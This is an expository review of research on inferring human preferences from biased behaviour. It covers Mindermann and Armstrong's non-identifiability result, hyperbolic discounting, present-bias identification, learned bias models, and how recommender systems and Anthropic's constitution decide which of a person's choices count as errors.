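Suppose a smoker smokes on mornings when there are cigarettes in the house, but abstains when getting one would mean walking to the shop. The table gives four pairs that explain this behaviour. Abstaining is worth 0 in all four.

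| Pair | How the planner chooses | Value of smoking at home | Value of walking to the shop to smoke | Best help, by these utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the most valuable option | 1 | −1 | Keep cigarettes in the house |
| Anti-rational | Takes the least valuable option | −1 | 1 | Send the smoker to the shop |
| Indifferent | Follows the observed routine, whatever its value | 0 | 0 | None |
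| Tempted | Adds 2 to the value of a cigarette in the house, then takes the most valuable option | −1 | −1 | Keep cigarettes out of the house |

The tempted pair is closest to what many smokers say about themselves. The other three are versions of pairs in the 2018 paper. All four predict every morning correctly, but each would lead an assistant to do something different.

Observing the smoker in new situations doesn't show which explanation is right. If the smoker gives up when the price doubles, the rational pair still fits if expensive cigarettes have negative value, the anti-rational pair fits if they have positive value, and the indifferent planner fits with one more rule in its routine. When the planner is unknown, the ambiguity can remain even if the person is observed in every environment. Mindermann and Armstrong distinguish this problem from two more familiar kinds of ambiguity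 in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every utility also leaves behaviour unchanged, but that is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. When two utility functions lead to the same actions in one environment, an observer can often separate them by watching the person in others.

Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, the paper notes that whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some utility function. The assistant can't use behaviour to rule out that utility function, because every utility function fits the behaviour when paired with some planner. This worst-case result doesn't mean that such a loss is likely.

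### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. We might expect this preference to eliminate a person who always picks the worst option. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

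1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can run it to produce the person's behaviour. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The indifferent pair is just the behaviour plus an instruction to ignore utilities. A rational pair is almost as short if it gives a utility of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Both are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
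3. Reversing the sign of every utility, and making the planner reverse the signs back, leaves behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program. So every pair has a twin of similar complexity with the opposite preferences.
4. A reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgments about bias, probably contains information that the behaviour doesn't.

The paper supports the last step with an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Suppose someone would pay $10 for a box of chocolates after thinking of a low number and $30 after a high one. A complete record of behaviour would include both prices but not what the chocolates are worth to the person without the bias, which might be $10, $20 or $30. A reasonable pair would have to specify this value for chocolates, wine, and everything else that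 people misjudge.

This step is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support with informal arguments. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is a single character, but only if they already knew the pair.

The point about twins is harder to answer, because there is no reason to expect the right twin to be the shorter program. An instruction to choose the largest number is no shorter than one to choose the smallest, and a list of someone's likes is no shorter than a list of their dislikes. Even a small difference in length would matter, but it might favour the wrong twin. A standard simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so a program ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely.

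### What the result leaves open

Nobody seriously believes in the anti-rational smoker, because we assume that people generally try to get what they want. We didn't derive that assumption from the smoker's behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They also note that people judge each other's irrationality all the time and often agree, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they haven't learned from observation. This agreement is useful to a developer, but it doesn't prove that the shared assumptions are correct.

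A researcher could in principle work out the human planner from evolutionary theory if our biases were efficient shortcuts for a limited brain in our ancestors' environment. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this would be extremely difficult and would assume that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for. People who use contraception are a clear counterexample to that assumption.

Despite this result, behaviour can be informative if we add a few assumptions. Assuming that people tend to choose what they value more rules out the anti-rational and indifferent pairs. We can also assume that a walk to the shop is equally unpleasant whatever it is for. The rational pair gives a cigarette a value of 1 and the walk a value of -2. If the smoker regularly makes the same walk for a newspaper, the rational pair implies that they value a newspaper more than twice as much as a cigarette.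 That is possible, but temptation is now a better explanation than it was before. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that researchers can find a small set of assumptions that would allow them to infer the rest from data.

### When the observer knows how the person discounts

Skalse and Abate make much stronger assumptions. Their observer has unlimited data on behaviour and knows the person's discount function, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or resolute. They study identifiability, meaning whether this information would single out one utility function. They prove that for any non-exponential discounting, behaviour can still leave the utility function too ambiguous for an assistant that discounts differently from the person.

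In the gym example, joining was worth −1 and exercising was worth −16, with a benefit worth 30 one step after exercising, for someone with k = 1. A second person might have the same k and values but also get a thrill worth 20 from joining, followed one step later by a sense of obligation worth −40, whether they exercise or go home. Both people give half weight to anything one step away, so the thrill and the obligation cancel when the second person is deciding whether to join. After they join, the obligation applies to both options and can't affect the choice between them. The two people therefore behave identically, even in how often they make random slips.

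| Plan | Without thrill and obligation | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Join and exercise, at the person's own discounting | 1 | 1 |
| Join and go home, at the person's own discounting | −1 | −1 |
| Join and exercise, undiscounted | 13 | −7 |
| Join and go home, undiscounted | −1 | −21 |

Going straight home is worth 0 to both people. An assistant that ignores delay should therefore send the first person to the gym and the second home, but nothing they do at this gym reveals which person is which.

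The same behaviour can fit two utility functions that have different best courses of action under the assistant's discounting. Whether this can happen depends on how much weight the person and the assistant each give to a reward one step away, compared with an immediate one. This ratio is 1/(1 + k) for a hyperbolic discounter and δ for an exponential one. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person's ratio differs from the assistant's, every utility function has such an alternative in any environment that always ends within a fixed number of steps and in which the person has some influence over where they go next.

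This result covers correction to no discounting at all, which the 2016 diner model implies. Skalse and Abate allow an exponential discount factor of 1, which gives a ratio of 1, and a hyperbolic discounter's ratio is always lower. If the assistant discounts exponentially by a factor of exactly 1/(1 + k), the ratios match and the theorem doesn't apply. A weaker theorem still applies because the two discount curves differ at later steps, but it guarantees only that the problem arises in some environment. With k = 1, for example, the person gives a weight of 1/3 to a reward two steps away and the assistant gives it 1/4. Only the weaker theorem applies when an assistant corrects a myopic person who looks at least one step ahead, since neither of them discounts the first step.

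If the assistant plans exactly as the person does, this ambiguity does no harm, because both utility functions lead to the same actions. It becomes a problem when the assistant tries to correct the person's discounting.

A modeller can reduce the ambiguity by restricting what can have utility, because the proof relies on being free to add any amount to the utility of reaching a state and subtract a matching amount afterwards. For example, assuming that a gym membership matters only because of its price and the exercise rules out the thrill and the obligation. The diner model is partly protected in this way, because its utilities belong mainly to restaurants and there is little room for hidden thrills at street corners. A modeller could also use a prior that makes such utility functions unlikely. But since both functions predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour will never change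 the relative confidence the prior gave them.

Watching the person in several environments can provide evidence. Suppose another gym makes new members wait one step before they can do anything. The obligation is now two steps from the front desk, so the second person gives it a weight of only a third, and it no longer cancels the thrill. If both people are sophisticated, they know they would go home after joining. The first values joining and going home at −1 and doesn't join, while the second values it at 5.67 and does. The observer can now tell them apart, as long as the thrill and the obligation are the same at both gyms.

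### Present bias in economic data

Economists have studied a similar question for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives an immediate reward full weight and a reward t steps away a weight of βδᵗ. The factor β measures present bias, and β = 1 means there is none. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) begins with a negative result much like Mindermann and Armstrong's. If the utility of one option is fixed at zero, then for any β and δ exactly one set of utilities reproduces all of a person's choices, so an economist cannot infer the degree of present bias from those choices without further assumptions.

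Their solution is to find something that affects a person's future but not their present enjoyment. Their example is shoppers who tend to stay loyal to a brand of margarine. A rival brand's price today helps predict its price next month, but it shouldn't change how much a shopper enjoys the brand they are buying now. If rivals' prices still affect how often shoppers choose this brand over some other spread, the shoppers must be thinking ahead.

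Two assumptions of this kind, known as exclusion restrictions, usually leave only a finite number of possible values for β and δ, but that number can be large. In a problem without an end date, its upper limit is the square of the number of states, or 14,400 for the 120 states in the margarine example. That example has 3,400 usable pairs of states, so in practice the data could narrow the possible values much further.

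The harder problem is to estimate β and δ separately, because the equations depend mostly on their product. A person with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 gives a weight of 0.665 to a reward one step away, and so does a person with β = 0.95 and δ = 0.7. At two steps their weights are 0.63 and 0.47, so an economist needs good data on longer delays to tell them apart. An assistant that regards present bias as an error and steady impatience as a preference should correct most of the first person's discounting and very little of the second's.

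Abbring and colleagues don't report how well their method works on the margarine data, because the surviving authors had lost access to the data by the time they posted the paper in 2025. An earlier analysis of the same data, which assumed steady discounting, estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. Taken literally, shoppers give less than 3% weight to anything four weeks away. It seems more likely that few people plan their margarine purchases, and that the model treated their lack of interest as impatience.

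The method also applies only to sophisticated people. Abbring and colleagues suggest that economists might do better to look for people who restrict their own future choices, since such restrictions are more direct evidence of present bias.

Data can at least count against exclusion restrictions, because the economist has to reject the model if no values of β and δ satisfy the equations. But no data could count against the further claim that β is an error, since the equations are the same with or without that claim.

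### Naive people who pass for sophisticated

Economists usually test whether people are sophisticated about their biases by asking them to predict their own behaviour. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025) argue that naive people can learn to pass this test without learning anything about their bias. In their model, a person stubbornly believes they are more patient than they are. They remember what they did but not how they felt at the time, so when they give in more often than expected, they explain it by revising their beliefs about something else.

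Suppose the number of parties a student goes to each month equals how enjoyable parties are, minus their later harm multiplied by the weight the student gives that harm. Enjoyment is 12 and the later harm is 10. The student gives the harm a weight of 0.7, believes the weight is 0.9, and would like it to be 1. So the student wants to go to 2 parties, expects to go to 3, and goes to 5.

The student concludes that parties must be more fun than they seemed. If each decision depends equally on this general belief and on an accurate impression of the party at hand, the belief settles at 16. The student now predicts going to 16 − 9 = 7 parties. In practice, the student averages the general belief of 16 with the impression of 12 to get 14, and goes to 14 − 7 = 7 parties. The prediction is correct, but a realistic person with the same bias would go to only 5.

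An economist who assumes that people know their own tastes will infer that the student is sophisticated, has a weight of 0.9 and really values parties at 16. The economist has therefore included part of the student's error in the utility function. An assistant that then removed all the present bias it could find would recommend 6 parties a month, although the student originally wanted 2.

A change in incentives can expose the mistake. If the later cost rises from 10 to 12, the student expects to cut back by 1.8 parties but cuts back by only 1.4. Heidhues and colleagues find some support for this in research on payday loans by Allcott and colleagues. Inexperienced borrowers had an estimated β of 0.73 but believed it was 0.92, while both figures were 0.86 for experienced borrowers. If borrowers had learned the truth, their belief should have fallen towards 0.73. In Heidhues and colleagues'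 model, the economist's estimate should instead rise to match the belief. The figure of 0.86 fits the model better because it is closer to 0.92 than to 0.73, and experienced borrowers also overestimated how they would respond to a new incentive to borrow less. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has explicitly tested for this kind of apparent sophistication.

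### Learning the bias from examples

Another approach is to train a neural network to learn the planner from many examples of behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, were motivated by the risk of assuming the wrong bias. They describe a student who starts a paper a month in advance, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that accounts for hyperbolic discounting but not overoptimistic planning might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

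Shah and colleagues accept that a network can't learn the planner without assumptions. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which they admit is strong because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks. That assumption still allows for someone who always picks the worst option, so they add one of two others. In one version, the network is given what the person wants in some of the tasks, learns the planner from those and applies it to the rest. In the other, they assume that the person is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts its planner and its estimates of the person's utilities together.

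They tested both versions on simulated people in small grid worlds, including optimal planners, naive and sophisticated discounters, myopic planners, and planners who were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each type also had a noisy counterpart. The table shows how much of the possible reward an assistant collected by planning well with the inferred utilities, averaged over all these people.

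| What the program assumed | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is optimal apart from softmax noise | 79.7% |
| Known utilities in some tasks | 89.5% |
| The person is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Only that the person plans consistently | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with an assumption that linked behaviour to what people want. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on a perfect planner, the inferred utilities were almost useless. The networks also planned imprecisely. For people who behaved optimally, an exact planning model earned 98.1% of the possible reward, about 10 percentage points more than the learned models. The researchers therefore conclude that, for now, it is better to combine learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

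In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner. They train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. This doesn't require assuming that people are trying to maximise anything, so the network can learn from clumsy attempts or even gestures. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data, and under standard assumptions, the network's inferences become as good as the behaviour allows. The network also came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' test.

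The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way in training as they do when the system is in use, and if someone supplies the correct rewards. In a simulation, the researchers know the rewards because they chose them. With real people, a researcher can assign a goal, such as moving a cup to a shelf, and record how people go about it, which is a good way to learn what mistakes they make at that task. But nobody assigned the smoker a goal, and people may pursue their own goals quite differently from goals a researcher assigns.

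For the smoker, someone would have to decide which reward to assign to each recorded morning's behaviour. If the labels give abstaining the higher reward, the network will learn that daily smoking is a sign of wanting to quit, and if they give smoking the higher reward, it will learn that smokers like to smoke. It could fit either set of labels equally well. The normative assumption is now in the training data instead of the planner's equations, and it may be harder to notice there. In Shah and colleagues' other version, the normative assumption is that people are close to optimal. That version can correct small departures from what a person wants, but will tend to treat a large and consistent one as a preference.

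### Why better prediction can mean worse inference

Choosing between these methods by how well they predict behaviour is risky under misspecification, when the agent model used for inference doesn't match how the person actually decides. As Steinhardt and Evans's example of the 99 days of boring work shows, errors in the planner and the utility function can cancel out in a prediction, but they no longer do so once an assistant replaces the planner with its own.

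Shah and colleagues give an example in their results for optimal people. They tested each program's predictions in new grid worlds with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, with no assumption of near-optimality | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned planner, assumed close to optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planning model | 25.7% | 98.1% |

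The ranking by prediction is exactly the reverse of the ranking by reward. The first method had learned a planner and utilities that worked well together, but the utilities were useless without that planner. The exact model's low score for prediction is partly misleading, because several moves are often equally good and a program can easily pick one that the person didn't. Even so, a developer who chose the method that predicted best would have chosen the one that was worst at showing what these people wanted.

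Testing in new environments doesn't solve this, since the walls had already moved. A better test would be to act on the inferred utilities and see whether the person ends up better off. In a simulation, the developer can check this against the true utilities. With real people, the developer needs some other standard for "better off", and can't get it from the behaviour used to infer the utilities.

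### What people say about their choices

A modeller could also ask the smoker, but speech is behaviour too, and a flexible enough planner can explain the answer away. If the smoker says they wish they could quit, the tempted pair looks much more plausible than the rational one. But a smoker who is happy to smoke might say this to please a doctor, and the anti-rational smoker would presumably say the opposite of what they wanted. To use the statement as evidence, the modeller has to assume that people are usually sincere and well informed when they judge their own choices, and that these judgments should count for more than the choices themselves.

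This is also a normative assumption, but it is easier to defend than a fixed list of biases because it lets each person say which of their own choices were mistakes. Smoking could then count as a mistake for someone who sees it as giving in to temptation, but not for someone who is content to smoke.

Mindermann and Armstrong doubt that people's judgments of their own rationality are stable enough to show which deviations are errors. They cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their values, and that people often fail to see their own biases. They also cite Slovic and Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

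Some of these findings are more damaging than others. Reflection is largely meant to let people change their minds after hearing an argument, but the order of the questions shouldn't affect their answers. A developer can check for unstable answers by asking again in a different order or on a different day, and can give more weight to answers that stay the same. The developer would still have to decide how long people should reflect, what they should know and whose arguments they should hear. Philosophers have proposed ideals such as reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgments until the two are consistent, but Mindermann and Armstrong object that all such proposals are underdefined and disputed.

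Stable answers can also be wrong. The student who goes to seven parties a month has come to believe that parties are more fun than they are, and would sincerely express that belief whenever asked. More reflection would probably strengthen the belief, because the student's own record of going to parties is the main evidence for it. A diary of how enjoyable each party was would be more useful, because the student has forgotten this.

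## How visible these choices are to users and reviewers

Behaviour can't show which deviations are errors, so a modeller has to decide, and other people can object only if they can find out what the decision was. A researcher reading the paper, an auditor reading the program, or a person whose choices the program corrects might want to know. Here, the modeller's decision is visible to one of them if they can find it without working backwards from the results.

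| Reader | What they can see | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher with the paper | The equations and the list of deviations | Why the list has those entries, and which traits have no place in the model |
| Auditor with the program | The line that discounts, the agent types, the limits on each quantity | Which of the program's results an assistant will act on |
| Person being corrected | A recommendation | That a model exists, and how it classified their behaviour |

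### What the 2016 paper states openly

Evans and colleagues disclose much about their choices. They introduce false beliefs and time inconsistency with the words "We consider two kinds of deviations from optimality", and they describe their ideal agent as having full knowledge and no discounting. They also say their experiments rely on people being good at inferring each other's preferences.

They don't argue for their ideal, an agent who gives full weight to rewards however distant they are. Their opening example, a smoker who regrets smoking, is a good reason not to treat every habit as a preference. It gives less support for measuring people against this ideal, because many people are impatient and don't regret it.

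The wording also becomes less neutral as the work moves from the model to its uses. "Deviation" could simply mean a difference, but a slide from Evans and colleagues' talk is headed "Human bias: Time inconsistency" and gives addiction, procrastination and impulsiveness as examples. Another slide lists three steps: build models that capture a range of biases, infer biases and preferences together, and, if this succeeds, "help humans overcome biases". The third step assumes that people would be better off without the biases, which the first two cannot establish because they are descriptive. Slides are terse, and few people would object to helping an addict, but the same parameter k also describes someone who just wants a doughnut sooner.

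The grant behind this work had a more explicit title, *Inferring Human Values: Learning "Ought", not "Is"*. According to the Future of Life Institute, the researchers planned to compare their algorithms' inferences with people's own judgments about their preferences. The 2016 experiments used the judgments of onlookers instead of the people being modelled.

### Where the decision sits in the program

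Evans and colleagues print a simplified program for the naive agent, and one line of it does the discounting:

`var u = 1/(1 + k*delay) * utility(state, action)`

The multiplier is outside `utility`, so the inferred utilities leave out any effect of delay. A programmer could move it inside, so that `utility` gave the value of a meal as the diner feels it from a distance. Both versions would predict the same behaviour, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. But an assistant that acted on `utility` would ignore the diner's impatience in the first version and cater to it in the second.

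An auditor would find no step in the program that removes errors, because the program infers everything about the agent, including k. A developer removes the errors later, by giving an assistant the utilities without k. Evans and colleagues point out that once a bias is part of the agent program, inference accounts for it automatically. This is convenient, but it also means that nobody has to write down that the bias is a mistake.

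Auditors will find an omission harder to notice than something written in the code. The settings for the agent's type, Y, contain no sign that steadily impatient people are missing.

The limits on the priors are also easy to overlook because they look like a technical detail. In the earlier doughnut example, the diner enters the doughnut shop only if k is above about 0.45. If a modeller capped k at 0.4 to save computation, the program could no longer attribute that diner's behaviour to temptation. It would have to change the restaurants' utilities or assume more noise.

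If an app put the café at the top of a list, the diner couldn't tell whether the program had inferred a dislike of doughnuts or a strong liking that it treated as temptation. The diner could easily correct the first inference by saying "I like doughnuts", but that wouldn't change the second, which already includes the liking.

### Whose judgment recommenders treat as the user's own

Recommender systems make choices of this kind for real people. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a media platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest absent-mindedly finishes it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

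In their model, as in Peysakhovich's, system 1 and system 2 share control of the user. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item hooks system 1, and the user goes on to the next one whatever system 2 wants. The average number of items the user consumes is

$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where the first term is the number system 2 wanted. System 2 gets a value v from each wanted item and nothing from the rest, and every item costs it W, the value of doing something else.

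Suppose that q is 0.9, v is 2 and W is 1, so system 2 wants ten items.

| Chance that an item hooks system 1 | Items consumed | Value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 29 if the user visits | −9, so the user stays away |

If a platform measured only the length of visits, it would appear to be improving until p reached about 0.91, when the user would quit altogether.

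Kleinberg and colleagues are unusually clear that they treat system 2's preferences as the "actual" ones, while acknowledging that one might say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. They support this choice with everyday regret and with experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and sometimes happier. This is good evidence that time spent on a platform can be a poor measure of welfare, but it doesn't show that system 1's enjoyment should count for nothing. The paper is theoretical, and no platform used the model.

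A user who understood how a recommender learns could try to correct it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead such a user would have to plan. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. The listener's system 2 decides whether to play what the recommender offers, and system 1 decides how long to keep listening. The singer holds the listener's attention for longer, so the recommender has an incentive to keep offering the singer's songs. The listener can discourage this by refusing those songs, but gives up some enjoyment by doing so.

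If other users' habits have made the singer the default, refusing is worthwhile only when

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_{\text{calm}}}{r_{\text{calm}} - r_{\text{singer}}}$$

where γ is the listener's discount factor, r is the reward from each kind of music, and the left side is roughly how many interactions ahead the listener plans. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the listener must plan more than five interactions ahead. If the singer is worth 9, the figure is ten.

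Shirali takes the "rational" system 2 to hold the user's true interests, following earlier models such as Kleinberg and colleagues'. A second choice, about discounting, is less obvious. The listener discounts exponentially, so their impatience is consistent over time. But Shirali adds up rewards without discounting when measuring what users lose by failing to steer the recommender, and classes any user who discounts as "myopic". A listener who simply cares less about later songs is therefore making a mistake by definition. Shirali states this definition openly but explains it only briefly, saying that comparing strategies requires it. This analysis is also purely mathematical.

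Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, use the traveller's experience as their standard. A trip's net utility is the benefit the traveller gets from the activity minus the disutility of getting there. One version of their recommender suggests a place only if the trip is likely enough to have a net utility of at least zero. Another suggests it only if the traveller would expect little regret compared with the best alternative.

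Uğurel and Yabe tested these rules on 250 simulated travellers over 60 days. Average net utility was 0.089 with an ordinary recommender and 0.242 with the second rule, and the share of travellers who would have done better by choosing for themselves fell from 39.7% to 31.3%. They acknowledge that they haven't validated their simulated travellers against data on real people.

Some simulated travellers choose by habit, and others give extra weight to losses. The same net-utility formula measures everyone's welfare, so a dislike of losses affects what travellers choose but isn't counted as something they care about. The paper states explicitly that a trip has no value in itself. An appendix adds that the recommender's estimate of the value of a traveller's time must stay between $5 and $50 an hour, so every hour of a drive through the hills counts as a cost, even for someone who enjoys it.

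| Work | Whose judgment counts | Support offered | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Forward-looking system 2 | Regret, and experiments on leaving social media | Mathematical model only |
| Shirali | Rational system 2, with its discounting removed | Earlier models of inconsistent users | Mathematical model only |
| Uğurel and Yabe | The traveller's experience, net of travel costs | Economic theory and travel research | Simulated travellers |

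Publishing the details lets readers catch mistakes. Uğurel and Yabe write that their rules close about two-thirds of the gap between an ordinary recommender and one given everyone's true preferences. Their published averages imply about half, since the better rule gains 0.153 out of a possible 0.288. A traveller with only the app could not check this.

### Stating the choice in prose

Companies that build AI assistants face a similar choice when a user asks for something that may not be good for them. Some publish their approach in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes in detail how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude and says it plays a crucial role in training. When it announced the document, Anthropic said that it explains both the values and the reasons for them. OpenAI publishes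 a comparable document, the Model Spec.

A critic writing in Lawfare quotes two core values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, "people's autonomy and right to self-determination" and "individual wellbeing". If a smoker asks where to buy cigarettes, autonomy favours answering, while wellbeing might favour mentioning quitting. The critic complains that Anthropic lists at least fourteen competing values in no particular order and leaves Claude to weigh them. The critic also argues that the values are those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

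That second objection shows the advantage of prose. Someone who thinks a family's judgment should sometimes outweigh an individual's can read those phrases and disagree with them without knowing any mathematics. An objection is more useful if it can change the text, and thezvi starts *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* by asking how and when Anthropic will amend the constitution.

Prose is much less exact than a formula about how a model will behave. From the diner model's formula, a reader can calculate that a meal three steps away gets a quarter of its full weight when k is 1. The phrase "individual wellbeing" allows no such calculation of how often Claude will mention quitting to a smoker, so an outsider would have to test Claude with many requests from smokers to find out.

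### Labels, comparisons and questions

Modellers could label which parts of a model they chose and which they inferred. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, divide a model's parameters into normative ones, which the investigator fixes, and descriptive ones, which the program learns from behaviour. They call these choices "active specifications", to distinguish them from factual claims about what happens in someone's head.

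In Jarrett and colleagues' main example, a simulated clinician tests a patient repeatedly before making a diagnosis. Each test is right 70% of the time and subtracts 1 from the clinician's utility. A correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 36. An unbiased clinician declares the patient ill after three positive tests in a row. Two biased clinicians do so after only two, one because they read too much into each test and the other because they require less evidence. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning couldn't distinguish these two biases. It inferred that both clinicians gave wrong diagnoses too small a penalty, about −27 and −26 instead of −36. Jarrett and colleagues' method could distinguish the biases when the utilities were fixed at the official values.

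But even with a label, the official values may be wrong. Suppose a third clinician has no bias and values a wrong diagnosis at −27. After two positive tests, stopping is worth 4.26 and testing again is worth 3.95, so the clinician stops. At −36, stopping would be worth 2.86 and testing again 3.24, so a method that fixes the value at −36 has to classify this clinician as biased. With the label, the clinician can at least see which number to dispute.

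Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method outside simulations, to the records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They concluded that clinicians were less optimistic about what they knew when diagnosing women and people over 75. That conclusion depends on values the researchers set, such as a cost of 1 for each brain scan.

Labelling takes little effort, but inverse planning would need two labels for each quantity, one for how the modeller obtained it and one for what the assistant does with it. In the 2016 diner model, for example, the utilities and k are both descriptive in Jarrett and colleagues' sense, but an assistant would keep only the utilities.

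Modellers could also report how their recommendations change under other classifications. In the platform example, under Kleinberg and colleagues' standard, the feed that hooks system 1 half the time is better than the one that hooks it 90% of the time. Modellers could instead assume that each item that hooks system 1 also gives the user some pleasure, and count that pleasure.

| Pleasure counted per hooking item | Less addictive feed | More addictive feed |
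|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 18.1 |

The recommendation reverses when the pleasure is worth more than about 0.7 per item. If a platform published this figure, its critics would have a specific number to argue about, and they might well reply that mindless scrolling is worth far less.

Researchers already publish some comparisons. Evans and colleagues' slides plot how much a procrastinator seems to value helping a friend under several models of the agent. Uğurel and Yabe varied the settings of their simulation and found the same ranking of recommenders in 34 of 35 cases. Neither comparison changes what counts as an error. To do that, Uğurel and Yabe would have to simulate some travellers who enjoy the journey. The number of comparisons would also grow quickly, since five disputed traits, each treated as either a preference or an error, give 32 versions of the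 model.

These comparisons could help an assistant decide when to ask the person. In the earlier gym example, where exercise brought a benefit of 30, joining was the better choice under two of the four standards and going home was better under the other two. If the benefit were 40, joining would be better under all four, and the assistant could skip the question. With a benefit of 30, it could explain the disagreement, so that the person knows what they are deciding, and let them choose. When the assistant asks would still matter, because this person's answer changes after joining.

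Surveys take users' time, and many users won't answer them. Kleinberg and colleagues expect that surveys will always be much rarer and more expensive than data on behaviour. They suggest using a few surveys to interpret the behavioural data, for example by checking whether users who stay longer report being better off. They also suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform, but warn against just minimising the time they regret, because that would count never visiting as an ideal result.

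Shirali considers an easier signal, a small button that users can press, with a little effort, to tell the recommender they aren't interested. Suppose the effort of pressing it subtracts 1 from the value the listener gets, and calm music holds their attention half as long as the singer does. If the singer is worth 8 to the listener and calm music 10, the listener has to plan only 3.5 interactions ahead instead of five. The button makes the recommender easier to steer, but it doesn't show the listener that the recommender had been treating long listening sessions as a sign of what they wanted.

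### Simple models compared with learned ones

Evans and colleagues' model arguably attracts criticism because its assumptions are explicit. Anyone who disagrees with the discount multiplier can point to the line that defines it and propose another, which isn't possible with a neural network trained to infer preferences. Many platforms don't model errors at all. Kleinberg and colleagues describe platforms that rank content by signals such as "likes, comments and playtime". Ranking content this way involves no discount multiplier, but it assumes that whatever holds people's attention is what they want.

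This is a good reason to prefer the explicit model for research. It is less help to the person receiving recommendations, who can't see either the multiplier or a network's weights. The simple model may also be too crude to run a real recommender. If so, developers would replace it with a learned one and lose the line that critics could point to.

Developers could keep part of the advantage by letting a learned system propose options and using a short, published rule to decide which ones reach the user. Uğurel and Yabe's recommenders work this way, applying a welfare test to the output of an ordinary ranking before the traveller sees it. A critic can dispute the test without understanding how the ranking works. The rule they found best held back 45% of possible recommendations, compared with 33% for the ordinary system. The ranking still orders the options that pass the test, so any habits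 or temptations it has learned to treat as preferences can affect what the traveller sees first.
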